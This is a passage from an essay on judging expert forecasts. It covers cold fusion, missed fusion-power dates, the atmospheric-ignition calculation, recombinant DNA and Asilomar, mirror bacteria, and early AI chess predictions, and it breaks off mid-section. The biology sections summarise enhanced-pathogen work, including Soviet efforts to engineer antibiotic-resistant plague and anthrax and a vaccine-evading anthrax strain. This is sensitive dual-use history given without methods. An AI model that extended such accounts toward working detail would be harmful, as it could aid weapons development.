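Fusing two deuterium nuclei releases an average of 3.65 MeV, or 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules, so producing one watt (one joule per second) takes 1.7 × 10¹² fusions per second. Half of them release a neutron. A one-watt cell should therefore emit about 0.9 × 10¹² neutrons per second, enough to kill someone working beside it within hours. Fleischmann and Pons reported about 40,000 per second, roughly one 20-millionth of that number, and other physicists soon cast doubt on even those.

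Fleischmann and Pons replied that most of the heat must come from an unknown nuclear process. That process would have had to produce almost no neutrons. Deuterium can also fuse into helium-4, but this is rare and releases the energy as a powerful gamma ray, which nobody detected. So the new process would also have had to turn millions of electronvolts into heat in the metal without emitting such a gamma ray.

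Getting the nuclei close enough to fuse was also a problem. Steven Koonin and Michael Nauenberg calculated that year that ordinary deuterium gas with the mass of the Sun would produce only a few fusions a year. Palladium holds a lot of deuterium, but the nuclei in it are usually further apart than the two in a deuterium molecule.

Many laboratories tried to repeat the experiment. A group at Georgia Tech announced on 10 April that it had found neutrons, then withdrew the claim within days because its detector was responding to heat. Groups at Caltech and MIT found neither extra heat nor fusion products. By the American Physical Society's meeting in Baltimore on 1 May, most physicists had rejected the original claim, announced less than six weeks earlier.

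The failed replications alone would not have justified such confidence so soon. Supporters could say that the other laboratories had used the wrong palladium or had not waited long enough for it to fill with deuterium, and after McGrath and Solter that defence was not absurd. But the neutron check applied to the cells that Fleischmann and Pons said had worked, so it didn't depend on anyone else reproducing their method.

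Two reviews for the US Department of Energy reached similar conclusions. In November 1989 a panel found no convincing evidence that cold fusion would lead to a useful source of energy and advised against a special research programme, though it supported modest funding for careful experiments. In 2004 the department asked 18 reviewers to look at the evidence again. They split about evenly on whether the evidence for unexplained heat was compelling, but two-thirds did not find the evidence for nuclear reactions conclusive, and only one was fully convinced. Unexplained heat might come from a measurement error, so it is much weaker evidence than nuclear products in the amounts expected from fusion.

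The most thorough later attempt began in 2015, when Google funded about 30 researchers to test several of the best-known claims. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion*, published in Nature in 2019 by Curtis Berlinguette and colleagues, reported no evidence of the claimed effects. The researchers heated metal powders in hydrogen and looked for extra heat, and they bombarded palladium with deuterium and looked for tritium. They had trouble making stable palladium samples containing as much deuterium as supporters said was necessary, so that part of the work was a weaker test.

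Fusion can happen at low temperatures, and Luis Alvarez's group saw it at Berkeley in 1956. A muon, a short-lived particle about 200 times as heavy as an electron, can replace an electron in a hydrogen molecule and pull the nuclei close enough to fuse. But making muons takes more energy than the resulting fusions release. In 1989 it was correct to dismiss the palladium cells, but not all fusion in cold matter.

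### Fusion power

Reactor designers mostly want to fuse deuterium with tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, at temperatures above 100 million degrees. At these temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from its nuclei. Fusion powers the Sun, and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, so experts had good grounds for saying that controlled fusion was possible in principle. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference in Geneva, predicted that someone would find a way to release fusion energy under control within two decades.

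That same year the British engineer John Lawson worked out how hot and dense the fuel had to be, and for how long. Each fusion of deuterium and tritium releases a neutron with 14.1 MeV, which escapes, and a helium nucleus with 3.5 MeV, which can stay and heat the fuel. In the form physicists now use, the Lawson criterion for ignition requires this heating to be at least as large as the losses:

n²⟨σv⟩E/4 ≥ C n²√T + 3nT/τ

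Here n is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, T is the temperature in units of energy, and E is the helium nucleus's 3.5 MeV. ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the nuclei react at that temperature. The first term on the right is energy lost as radiation, with C a constant. The second is heat that leaks out, and τ, the energy confinement time, is the plasma's heat content divided by the rate at which it leaks. Dividing by n² and rearranging gives

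nτ ≥ 3T / (⟨σv⟩E/4 − C√T)

Below about 4.3 keV, or 50 million degrees, the plasma cannot ignite at any density, because it loses more energy through radiation than it gains from the helium that fusion produces. At 15 keV, ⟨σv⟩ is about 2.7 × 10⁻²² cubic metres per second, and nτ has to be about 2 × 10²⁰ for ignition. A plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, far thinner than air, must therefore hold its heat for about two seconds. To break even, with fusion giving out as much energy as the heaters put in, it needs to hold its heat for only about a sixth of that time.

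Physicists often measure progress by the triple product, which is density (n) times temperature (T) times confinement time (τ). Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, warn that this measure can mislead, because extra density can make up for a shorter confinement time but not for too low a temperature.

Lawson did not consider how anyone would confine the plasma, and his original calculation left out heat lost by conduction. Physicists in the 1950s therefore knew roughly what they had to achieve but not how fast a real plasma would leak, and it leaked much faster than they hoped. In January 1958 British scientists announced that ZETA, a ring-shaped machine at Harwell, was producing neutrons, and John Cockcroft said he was 90% certain they came from thermonuclear fusion. By May the team had found that the neutrons came instead from a few nuclei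 that the unstable plasma had accelerated.

Official plans kept setting dates:

| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| Bhabha, 1955: controlled fusion energy within two decades | No machine was close to breakeven in 1975 |
| US government plan, 1976: a demonstration plant between 1990 and 2005, depending on funding | Nobody built one |
| US Congress, 1980: a demonstration plant around 2000 | Nobody built one |
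| ITER, an international reactor project, 2006: first plasma in 2016 | The 2024 schedule puts the start of research in 2034 |
| US National Ignition Facility: ignition by 2012 | Ignition in December 2022 |

The 1976 plan is hard to judge because its dates depended on funding that the American programme never received. The plan included a level of spending at which its planners expected fusion power never to arrive, and in later decades the programme got about that much or less. ITER and the National Ignition Facility got most of their money and still missed their dates by a decade or more, so funding explains only part of the missed dates in fusion.

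The National Ignition Facility, in California, uses lasers to crush a tiny capsule of fuel, which burns before it can fly apart. A shot in August 2021 met one definition of ignition used by physicists, because helium from the fusion reactions heated the fuel enough for the burning to spread. But the US National Academies' definition required the fuel to release more fusion energy than the lasers delivered. The facility first achieved this on 5 December 2022, with a gain of 1.5, and by April 2025 it had reached 4.13. These gains leave out the electricity that runs the lasers, about 300 megajoules a shot. Even in the 2025 record shot, the fusion energy was only about 3% of that electricity.

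No machine that holds the plasma with magnets had reached breakeven when Wurzel and Hsu published their 2025 review. The highest gain in a tokamak, the most common type, was still the one achieved in 1997 by the JET machine in England. In 2023 JET produced a record 69 megajoules of fusion energy in one pulse, but the gain was only 0.37. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that practical power needs a gain of at least about 20 with magnets and 100 with lasers. A plant also has to make its own tritium, withstand damage from neutrons and compete on cost. A laser plant would probably have to fire several times a second, while the National Ignition Facility fires at most a few times a day.

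At the start of 2026 no fusion plant had supplied electricity to a grid. Commonwealth Fusion Systems planned to start SPARC, a compact tokamak designed to pass breakeven, in 2027, and Helion had agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. ITER was not expected to run on deuterium and tritium until 2039.

### What the failures tested

McGrath and Solter's failed experiments tested only one way of cloning. They varied the age of the nucleus but always put it into the same kind of cell, so repeating the experiment would have made them more confident in a wrong conclusion. Their results also gave no reason to expect cloning to fail with unfertilized eggs, the obvious alternative, which they had avoided only because mouse eggs were fragile.

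The evidence against cold fusion was much broader. Laboratories used different equipment and palladium, though they could have shared an unknown fault. Ordinary deuterium fusion would have emitted neutrons in any cell that produced watts of heat, however its palladium was prepared, and the expected neutrons were missing. Supporters could answer this argument only by proposing a new kind of nuclear reaction, and thirty years of further work produced no good evidence for one.

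Failed fusion machines tested particular designs at particular sizes, and physicists could measure how far each one fell short. A tokamak's gain of 0.37 is evidence that it cannot power a city, but weak evidence against a larger tokamak or one with stronger magnets. The missed dates are good evidence that the people who set them were unreliable forecasters. After seventy years of such promises, a reader has reason to doubt Helion's 2028 date even if the company's physics is sound.

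## Judging harm before it has happened: atmospheric ignition and recombinant DNA

In the cases so far, experts disagreed about whether something would work, and someone could usually settle the question by making it work. Claims about hazards are harder to score, because a case stays undecided when people take precautions and no harm follows, as with the nitrites in cured meat.

Suppose a new laboratory technique has a 50% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, twenty years of careless use have a 90% chance of causing an accident, and twenty years of careful use have a 10% chance. After twenty careless years without an accident, the probability that the technique is dangerous falls from 50% to about 9%. After twenty careful years without an accident, it falls only to about 47%, so the careful users have learned little about whether the technique is dangerous.

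### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1903, the year Soddy compared the Earth to a storehouse of explosives, Rutherford joked that the right detonator might start a wave of atomic disintegration through all matter and make the world vanish in smoke. Neither man had a particular reaction in mind, so there was no way to calculate whether this could happen.

In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer gathered a group of theorists in Berkeley to discuss the design of an atomic bomb. Edward Teller asked whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if the explosion heated it enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release enough energy to heat the air around them, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

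Hans Bethe doubted it at once, but Arthur Compton, who was in charge of the bomb work in Chicago, took it seriously. He later told the novelist Pearl Buck that it would have been better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, a remark that Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces. Buck also wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Writers have since repeated that number as if the physicists had calculated it, but their surviving report compares energies and gives no probability. Bethe recalled in 1991 that Teller had given the problem to Emil Konopinski, who found ignition "incredibly impossible", according to Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*

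Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in a secret report of August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose. For each nitrogen nucleus,

gain per second = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × Q

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (4 × 10¹⁹), Q is the energy of one reaction (17.7 MeV) and ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the nuclei react, as in the Lawson criterion. The half is there because each reaction uses two nuclei. Nobody had measured the cross section, σ, so they assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react, which made it 2 barns. If T is the temperature in MeV, the gain comes to about 0.42√T MeV per microsecond.

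The main loss of energy is through radiation. Hot nuclei pass energy to the surrounding electrons, which radiate whenever a nucleus deflects them. Air is so transparent to this radiation that it escapes without heating the air nearby. The burning can spread only if the reactions release more energy than the burning air loses.

They found that the loss exceeded the gain at every temperature. The ratio of loss to gain, which they called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. At 10 MeV the formula gives a gain of 1.3 MeV per microsecond, so the loss was about 2.1 MeV per microsecond.

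Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, so most of their errors would have made the true safety margin larger than a factor of 1.6. That factor was still small compared with the error of Frisch and Peierls, who had been wrong about the critical mass by a factor of nearly 80. But no bomb could bring the air to that temperature anyway. They estimated that a bomb would have to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius, because particles from the reactions would escape from a smaller one. By their figures, this would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material, and the first bomb had fissioned about one kilogram. In a hot region that large, the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, which would stop the reaction.

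However, they could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning", and they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In 1946, before a planned underwater test, the physicist Percy Bridgman worried that a bomb might ignite the sea. Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood settled both questions in 1979. They calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium as the oceans contain.

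### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had predicted about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September.

The designers had overlooked a reaction in the bomb's fuel, a compound of deuterium and lithium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium, and the tritium then fuses with the deuterium. More than half of the lithium was the heavier isotope, lithium-7, which the designers expected to do almost nothing. But a fast neutron can break lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. The extra tritium produced more fusion, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium around the fuel.

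Both groups of physicists were calculating the effects of fusion reactions that nobody had fully measured. The Bravo designers wanted the most likely yield, so they added up the reactions they thought were important, but they missed one and their result was too low. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted an upper limit, so they assumed that every collision between nitrogen nuclei caused a reaction. An overlooked reaction between these nuclei could not have raised their figure much. An upper limit is much safer to rely on than a best estimate when a harm can happen only once.

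### Recombinant DNA: a technique that already worked

Biologists in the 1970s could not put an upper limit on the danger of recombinant DNA. To make it, a biologist cuts DNA from two organisms with an enzyme that recognizes a particular sequence. The cut ends stick to each other, and a second enzyme seals them. The biologist usually inserts the new piece into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and puts the plasmid into bacteria, which copy it along with their own DNA as they multiply.

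Herbert Boyer, Stanley Cohen and their colleagues put recombinant DNA into bacteria in 1973, so nobody disputed that it was feasible. Experts disagreed about what the altered bacteria might do.

The recombinant DNA case began with an experiment at Stanford. Grace (2015) recounts in *The Asilomar Conference* that Paul Berg's group there joined bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals. The next step was to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, worried that if the bacteria escaped and settled in people, they might spread a cause of cancer. After talking to colleagues and friends, Berg dropped the experiment.

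At the Gordon Research Conference on nucleic acids in 1973, Boyer described how to combine DNA from any two organisms far more easily. The participants were excited and uneasy, and they voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. The academy set up a committee under Berg, which published a letter in July 1974. It asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment:

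- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that such bacteria did not already have
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself

The committee also asked scientists to think carefully before putting any animal DNA into bacteria, since the DNA might contain hidden tumour viruses. Grace reports that everyone complied, although some disagreed. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the letter but soon changed his mind.

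In February 1975 scientists from around the world met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and journalists present, to decide whether the pause should end. They had little evidence. Bernard Davis reasoned from natural selection that a bacterium carrying foreign genes would be at a disadvantage and die out. Others imagined what might happen if a new gut bacterium, such as one that could digest cellulose, spread around the world. Answering such questions required knowledge of how gut infections spread, which most of the molecular biologists there probably lacked, as Grace notes.

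The meeting recommended continuing the work with precautions that matched the estimated danger. Watson, Cohen and Joshua Lederberg voted against the final statement. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into rules for the research it funded. The rules set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed building with airlocks. They also required biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and banned a few kinds of experiment.

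### Testing the danger on mice

The rules rested on guesses, and over the next few years researchers replaced some of them with measurements. Most laboratories used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in culture since the 1920s. In 1975 two British bacteriologists reported that K-12 usually lasted only a few days in the guts of volunteers who swallowed it. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in gut infections agreed that nobody was likely to turn K-12 into an epidemic germ by accident.

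That left the original worry about tumour viruses. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at the NIH tested it with polyoma, a virus that can infect mice at a tiny dose. In a maximum-containment laboratory, they put polyoma DNA into weakened K-12, then gave mice the live bacteria by mouth or injection. If viral DNA had escaped from the bacteria and started an infection, the mice would have made antibodies against polyoma.

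Polyoma DNA carried in a plasmid infected none of the mice. The plasmid had not damaged the viral DNA, which was infectious again once the researchers cut it out. They also tried a bacterial virus as the carrier. It did not infect mice when it carried one copy of the polyoma DNA, but when it carried two copies joined end to end, injecting it infected some mice, though far less readily than polyoma itself does. The virus needs its DNA to form a closed ring. Two copies in a row can recombine and release a complete ring, but a single copy in the middle of other DNA has no simple way to form one.

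The team published these results in 1979, and many scientists took them as good evidence that such experiments were safe. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon objected in Nature that the result with two copies was evidence against safety, because it showed that a tumour virus could travel by a new route. They were right that this contradicted the simplest reassurance, that viral DNA in a bacterial carrier is harmless. But infection by injection of a purified carrier is very different from an epidemic, and the live bacteria, whose test resembled an accident much more closely, caused no infection when given by mouth or injected.

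The NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA research at the start of 1979 and again in 1980, and within a few years it had exempted most work with E. coli K-12. Grace writes that by 2015 the rules placed few constraints on the research.

### Was it a false alarm?

In 1995, Berg and Maxine Singer, another organizer of Asilomar, wrote in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences that scientists had done millions of experiments with recombinant DNA with no documented harm to public health. Biologists had also learned that genes often move between species in nature, which made the laboratory combinations seem less strange. On this reading, the scientists of 1974 were sensible to stop and check, and their findings were reassuring.

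This record is informative because the rules were relaxed. If every laboratory had kept to the 1976 precautions, the lack of accidents would have been as uninformative as the twenty careful years in the example above. Most of those millions of experiments used light precautions, so the record is strong evidence against the idea that ordinary gene splicing often creates dangerous organisms. It is weaker evidence about rare combinations that regulators still restrict.

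The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the reassessment was partly political. In 1977 Congress was considering bills to regulate the research, biologists wanted to stop the bills, and companies had begun to invest. According to Wright, the experts at Falmouth and similar meetings answered a narrow question, whether K-12 could cause an epidemic, and leading scientists then presented the answer to the public as if it covered the whole field. It did not cover other bacteria or the risk to people who worked with them every day.

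Wright's account explains why the NIH loosened the rules as early as it did and on evidence about one strain. The record Berg and Singer describe shows that the decision turned out well, but the NIH did not have that record in 1979. A sceptic at the time could fairly have asked for tests on more organisms.

The technique can also make a germ more dangerous by accident. In 2001 Australian researchers who wanted to make mice infertile reported that they had put a mouse gene for an immune signal, interleukin-4, into mousepox virus. The new virus killed mice that are naturally resistant to mousepox and even some that had been vaccinated. Mousepox does not infect people, but the result shows that the general claim of 1974, that a spliced organism could be more dangerous than its parents, was correct. The particular fear about cancer-causing gut bacteria still looks very much like a false alarm.

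### The question Asilomar left out

Asilomar's organizers excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people from the agenda. One justification for leaving out weapons was that a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, dealt with them. The convention, which bans such weapons, came into force in March 1975, a month after the meeting.

The Soviet Union had signed the treaty but was secretly building a large weapons programme, which Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Genetic engineering was one of the programme's main purposes from the early 1970s, and its scientists tried to make bacteria, such as those that cause plague and anthrax, resistant to antibiotics. This was close to the first kind of experiment that Berg's committee had asked everyone to postpone.

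Some of the work succeeded, at least in the laboratory. Sergei Popov, who later emigrated, described putting a gene fragment into the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, which made the immune systems of infected guinea pigs attack their own nerves. In 1997 scientists at Obolensk, formerly one of the programme's main institutes, reported adding two genes from a related species to anthrax bacteria. The altered strain killed hamsters that had received the standard Russian vaccine.

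There is no public evidence that anyone has used an engineered germ of this kind as a weapon. David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organizers, told Grace's project forty years later that natural organisms were still more promising as weapons than artificial ones. He may be right about their usefulness, but people who intended harm were the most likely to cause it with recombinant DNA, and the meeting's precautions, such as weakened bacteria and sealed rooms, could not stop them.

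### Mirror bacteria

On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, published a warning in Science alongside a 299-page technical report, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. They asked that nobody create mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Their warning includes a judgment about feasibility and a claim about hazard, and nobody can yet assess the accuracy of either.

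Many biological molecules have left-handed and right-handed forms, which are mirror images of each other. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA with right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would be reversed. Existing life cannot evolve into a mirror bacterium, because all these molecules would have to reverse at once, so someone would have to build it.

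Chemists can already make mirror DNA more than a thousand units long, and they have made a mirror enzyme that copies genetic information into RNA. They cannot yet make a mirror ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins and itself contains more than 50 of them. Nor has anyone built a living cell, mirror or natural, from separate parts. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) puts mirror life at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) puts it ten to thirty years away.

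Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, set out the hazard claim most fully. They argue that a mirror bacterium's population would grow if its deaths fell further than its births. It would multiply slowly, because most of the sugars in nature would have the wrong handedness for it. But some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and *E. coli* can live on a suitable one at only 20 millionths of a gram per litre. The mirror bacterium would also lose most of its enemies. The viruses that kill bacteria could not reproduce inside it, because its machinery could not read their genes, and microbes that swallowed it could not digest it.

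The same reasoning applies inside an animal. Immune cells recognize bacteria by the shapes of their molecules, and most of the cells' receptors would not fit mirror molecules. Antibodies might still bind to a mirror protein, but a strong antibody response usually requires other cells to cut the protein up and display the pieces, and natural enzymes would cut it poorly. Cooper and Sweere compare the result to inherited immune defects. At least 40% of children born without one of two immune mechanisms die despite intensive treatment, and a mirror infection would probably disable more than one mechanism.

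Some steps in this argument have experimental support. In one test, researchers could still detect mirror DNA in pond water after a year, but ordinary DNA was gone after a day. Other steps are inferences. Nobody knows whether natural surroundings would poison a mirror cell, or how well the parts of the immune system that do not depend on handedness would compensate for those that do.

Earlier enthusiasts had started from the same facts and expected mirror life to be safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* reports that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis proposed in *Regenesis* that it would be self-contained because it could not interact with other life. They gave too little weight to the natural enemies that keep bacteria in check, which could not interact with it either. Church later signed the 2024 warning. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that other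 signatories had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it.

The materials scientist Richard Robinson said in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) that biologists were "nowhere near" a working mirror cell and that much of the discussion was speculative. His objection is mainly about feasibility, and the people who signed the warning also think mirror bacteria are many years away.

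The biochemist David Perrin disputes how harmful mirror organisms would be, and expects them to be less of a threat than drug-resistant germs. In Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, he points out that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others.

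Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, give some support to Perrin's first point. The anthrax bacterium has a coat made of a mirror amino acid, and a vaccine based on that coat produced antibodies that helped immune cells swallow the bacteria. Imperiale and Casadevall conclude that the immune system would not be "completely defenseless", but that it would be unwise to depend on this kind of response. They also suggest that mirror microbes might already live undetected on Earth, which would mean that other life can cope with them, though they know of no evidence for this. They still judge that the risks of making mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits.

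Cooper and Sweere agree with Perrin that two families of antibiotics should work, but reply that antibiotics usually need help from the patient's immune system and that nobody could treat wild plants and animals. Perrin's evidence is a good reason to doubt that a mirror infection would be as deadly as the warning suggests. It does not address the argument about soil and oceans, where immune systems matter less and nobody could remove an established population.

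Researchers can safely test some of the questions about mirror bacteria. Cooper and Sweere suggest growing ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients, which should show how mirror bacteria would fare on ordinary nutrients. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, is offering grants for work on how the immune system and antibiotics act on mirror molecules. These experiments resemble the polyoma tests, after which the NIH could loosen its rules gradually and watch for trouble. That would not be possible with an organism that nobody could recall after its release.

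Restraint is also easier to argue for with mirror life than it was with recombinant DNA in 1974, because recombinant DNA was obviously useful. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes speakers at scientific meetings in Japan who expected mirror life to bring new drugs and materials. WHO answers that chemists could probably make enough mirror molecules for medicine without any mirror bacteria. If so, the world would give up little by not building the bacteria, and even a fairly small chance of disaster would be reason enough not to build them.

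Institutions have mostly accepted this, though none of the steps described here binds a laboratory that has its own funding. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they will not fund attempts to create mirror organisms, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium, according to ECOticias. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments, with regulation to follow. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) progress report, published in July, lists advances in mirror biology as a longer-term risk.

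Scientists have not agreed on where research should stop. Some want to prohibit building a mirror ribosome, since a mirror cell could not live without one. Others want to build one because it would make mirror proteins for drugs much more cheaply, and a ribosome in a test tube cannot reproduce. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience would prefer that nobody made one, but told Science Focus he could accept one being made if nobody ever put it into a cell.

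## Judging what a task requires: chess, Go and other AI milestones, 1957 to 2016

Nobody in the 1950s could calculate whether a computer would ever play master chess or prove an important theorem, in the way that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had calculated whether burning nitrogen would spread. Experts on AI instead asked what abilities such a task requires of a person, and whether a machine could have them.

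Sceptics usually argued in three steps:

1. Chess, Go and translation take insight or understanding.
2. Machines have no insight or understanding.
3. Therefore machines will do these tasks badly.

The evidence that a task takes insight came from watching people, who examine fewer than a hundred chess positions before a move. A machine that examines millions might not need insight. Chess programs eventually won mostly without it, though the Go programs that won had first learned something close to it.

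### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the first AI researchers, were the best-known optimists. On 14 November 1957 Simon gave a speech they had written together, which was published the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). He said the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create" (quoted in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020).

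Simon and Newell also reasoned from what a task requires. They thought people solve hard problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow the possibilities to examine, and that a computer could follow the same rules. Their program, the Logic Theorist, had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous logic textbook. Other programs played fair checkers and composed counterpoint. Simon warned that such examples were "still very few", but he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. He also expected that computers would write music critics valued and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs.

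None of this had happened by 1967. The best chess program then played like an average tournament player, and the world champion did not lose a match to a computer until 1997. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time* reports that Simon later said he was off by a factor of four, predicting ten years instead of forty. The theorem took about as long, as a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem unsolved since the 1930s, in 1996, though a person had thought of the conjecture.

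Early AI results in mathematics had looked better than they were. A geometry program proved one of the first theorems in Euclid, that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, using a proof that Pappus had published around AD 300. One reviewer praised the program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. In 1960 the program's author wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but in 1963 they were not doing so.

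The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had seen the same mistake in machine translation. Researchers had quickly solved many problems and thought they were nearly finished, but those were the easy problems. Simon and Newell had good evidence that computers could do simple versions of these tasks, but almost no evidence about how much harder the full versions were.

### What Dreyfus and Lighthill ruled out

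The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus collected these failures for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), he pointed out that Newell and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves. He also tried to explain why progress had stalled.

Dreyfus's evidence was a transcript of a chess player thinking aloud. The player first notices that an enemy rook is undefended, which Dreyfus called "zeroing in", and only then works through possible moves, which he called "counting out". Dreyfus argued that the player could not have found the rook by checking every piece in turn, and must have had a sense of the whole board at the edge of his attention. A computer, in Dreyfus's view, could only count out, and the number of positions to count grows exponentially with the number of moves it looks ahead.

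Dreyfus did not think programmers could write rules for zeroing in either. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and whether a checkmate is coming, and some of those judgments depend on which pieces are in danger. A complete definition of danger would therefore be circular, and a program using a simpler one would play crudely.

He concluded that digital computers could handle checkers and simple logic, but could do only a little in chess and Go and could not handle everyday language. He took current difficulties as a sign that "the boundary is near". But he allowed that a completely different kind of machine might do better, and that a chess player with a computer to do the counting would be formidable.

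Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which Daily Papert reproduces. He complained that Dreyfus took his inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe none existed. In 1967 Dreyfus played MIT's chess program, Mac Hack, and lost.

The mathematician James Lighthill was an outsider too. Britain's Science Research Council asked him for an independent opinion, and he spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In his survey, published in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), he blamed most of the field's disappointments on the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of ways to combine facts as a program stores more of them. He concluded that programs succeeded only when people had supplied a great deal of knowledge about a narrow subject. He called handwriting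 recognition "completely out of reach" and thought the prospects for useful machine translation were poor.

Respected scientists had written to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence might arrive in the 1980s and that machines might surpass people by 2000. He sided with those who thought general systems that learn from a large store of knowledge were an unrealistic hope for the twentieth century, and he refused to speculate about later developments. British universities and funders then lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

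| Claim | What happened | How long it held |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus: computers can do only a little in chess | A program reached master level in 1983, and another beat the world champion in 1997 | 18 to 32 years |
| Dreyfus: the same is true of Go | A program beat one of the world's best players in 2016 | 50 years |
| Lighthill: handwriting is out of reach | Machines were reading handwritten bank cheques by the mid-1990s | Just over 20 years |
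| Lighthill: useful translation is unlikely | A free web translator drew a mass audience from 1997 | About 25 years |
| Lighthill: no general learning systems before 2000 | Nobody built one by then | Correct |

Most of these claims were sound as judgments of what known methods could do. The programs of 1965 and 1972 could not do the tasks, and faster versions would still have failed at most of them. Lighthill's forecast was the best of the group because it gave a date. Dreyfus was wrong to treat the failures of one style of programming as a limit on digital computers.

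### The Levy bet

In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat the AI researcher John McCarthy in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy said that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) recounts that Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong, and that McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, each took half the bet. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Seymour Papert and another researcher later joined their side of the bet.

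McCarthy was optimistic about the date even though he wrote in his reply to Lighthill, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, that master-level play would "require more than just improving the present methods of searching trees". He thought a program would have to recognize the patterns that make up "chess ideas". He agreed with Dreyfus on this point but expected programmers to find a way to do it.

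Levy became more confident as the years passed. Around 1973 he wrote that an electronic world champion belonged "only in the pages of a science fiction book". He won the bet in Toronto in 1978, beating the program Chess 4.7 by 3½ to 1½, but he lost one game and drew another. In a 1979 interview, which Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* sets beside the earlier remark, he said he was sure that a computer would become world champion. In 1989 he lost all four games of a match against Deep Thought, a machine built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University.

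The programmer Ken Thompson recalled that in the mid-1970s Levy also told him computers would never be able to play the ending of rook and pawn against rook, in which Levy was an expert. Thompson went to his hotel room and worked out that a computer could solve every possible position in advance and store the answers in a table. A program could then look up the right move without any feel for endings. Thompson spent about ten years on such tables.

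### What the ratings showed

Chess players have ratings that rise and fall with their results, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. By the late 1970s programs had ratings too, so a forecaster could look at how fast those ratings were rising without judging whether chess required insight.

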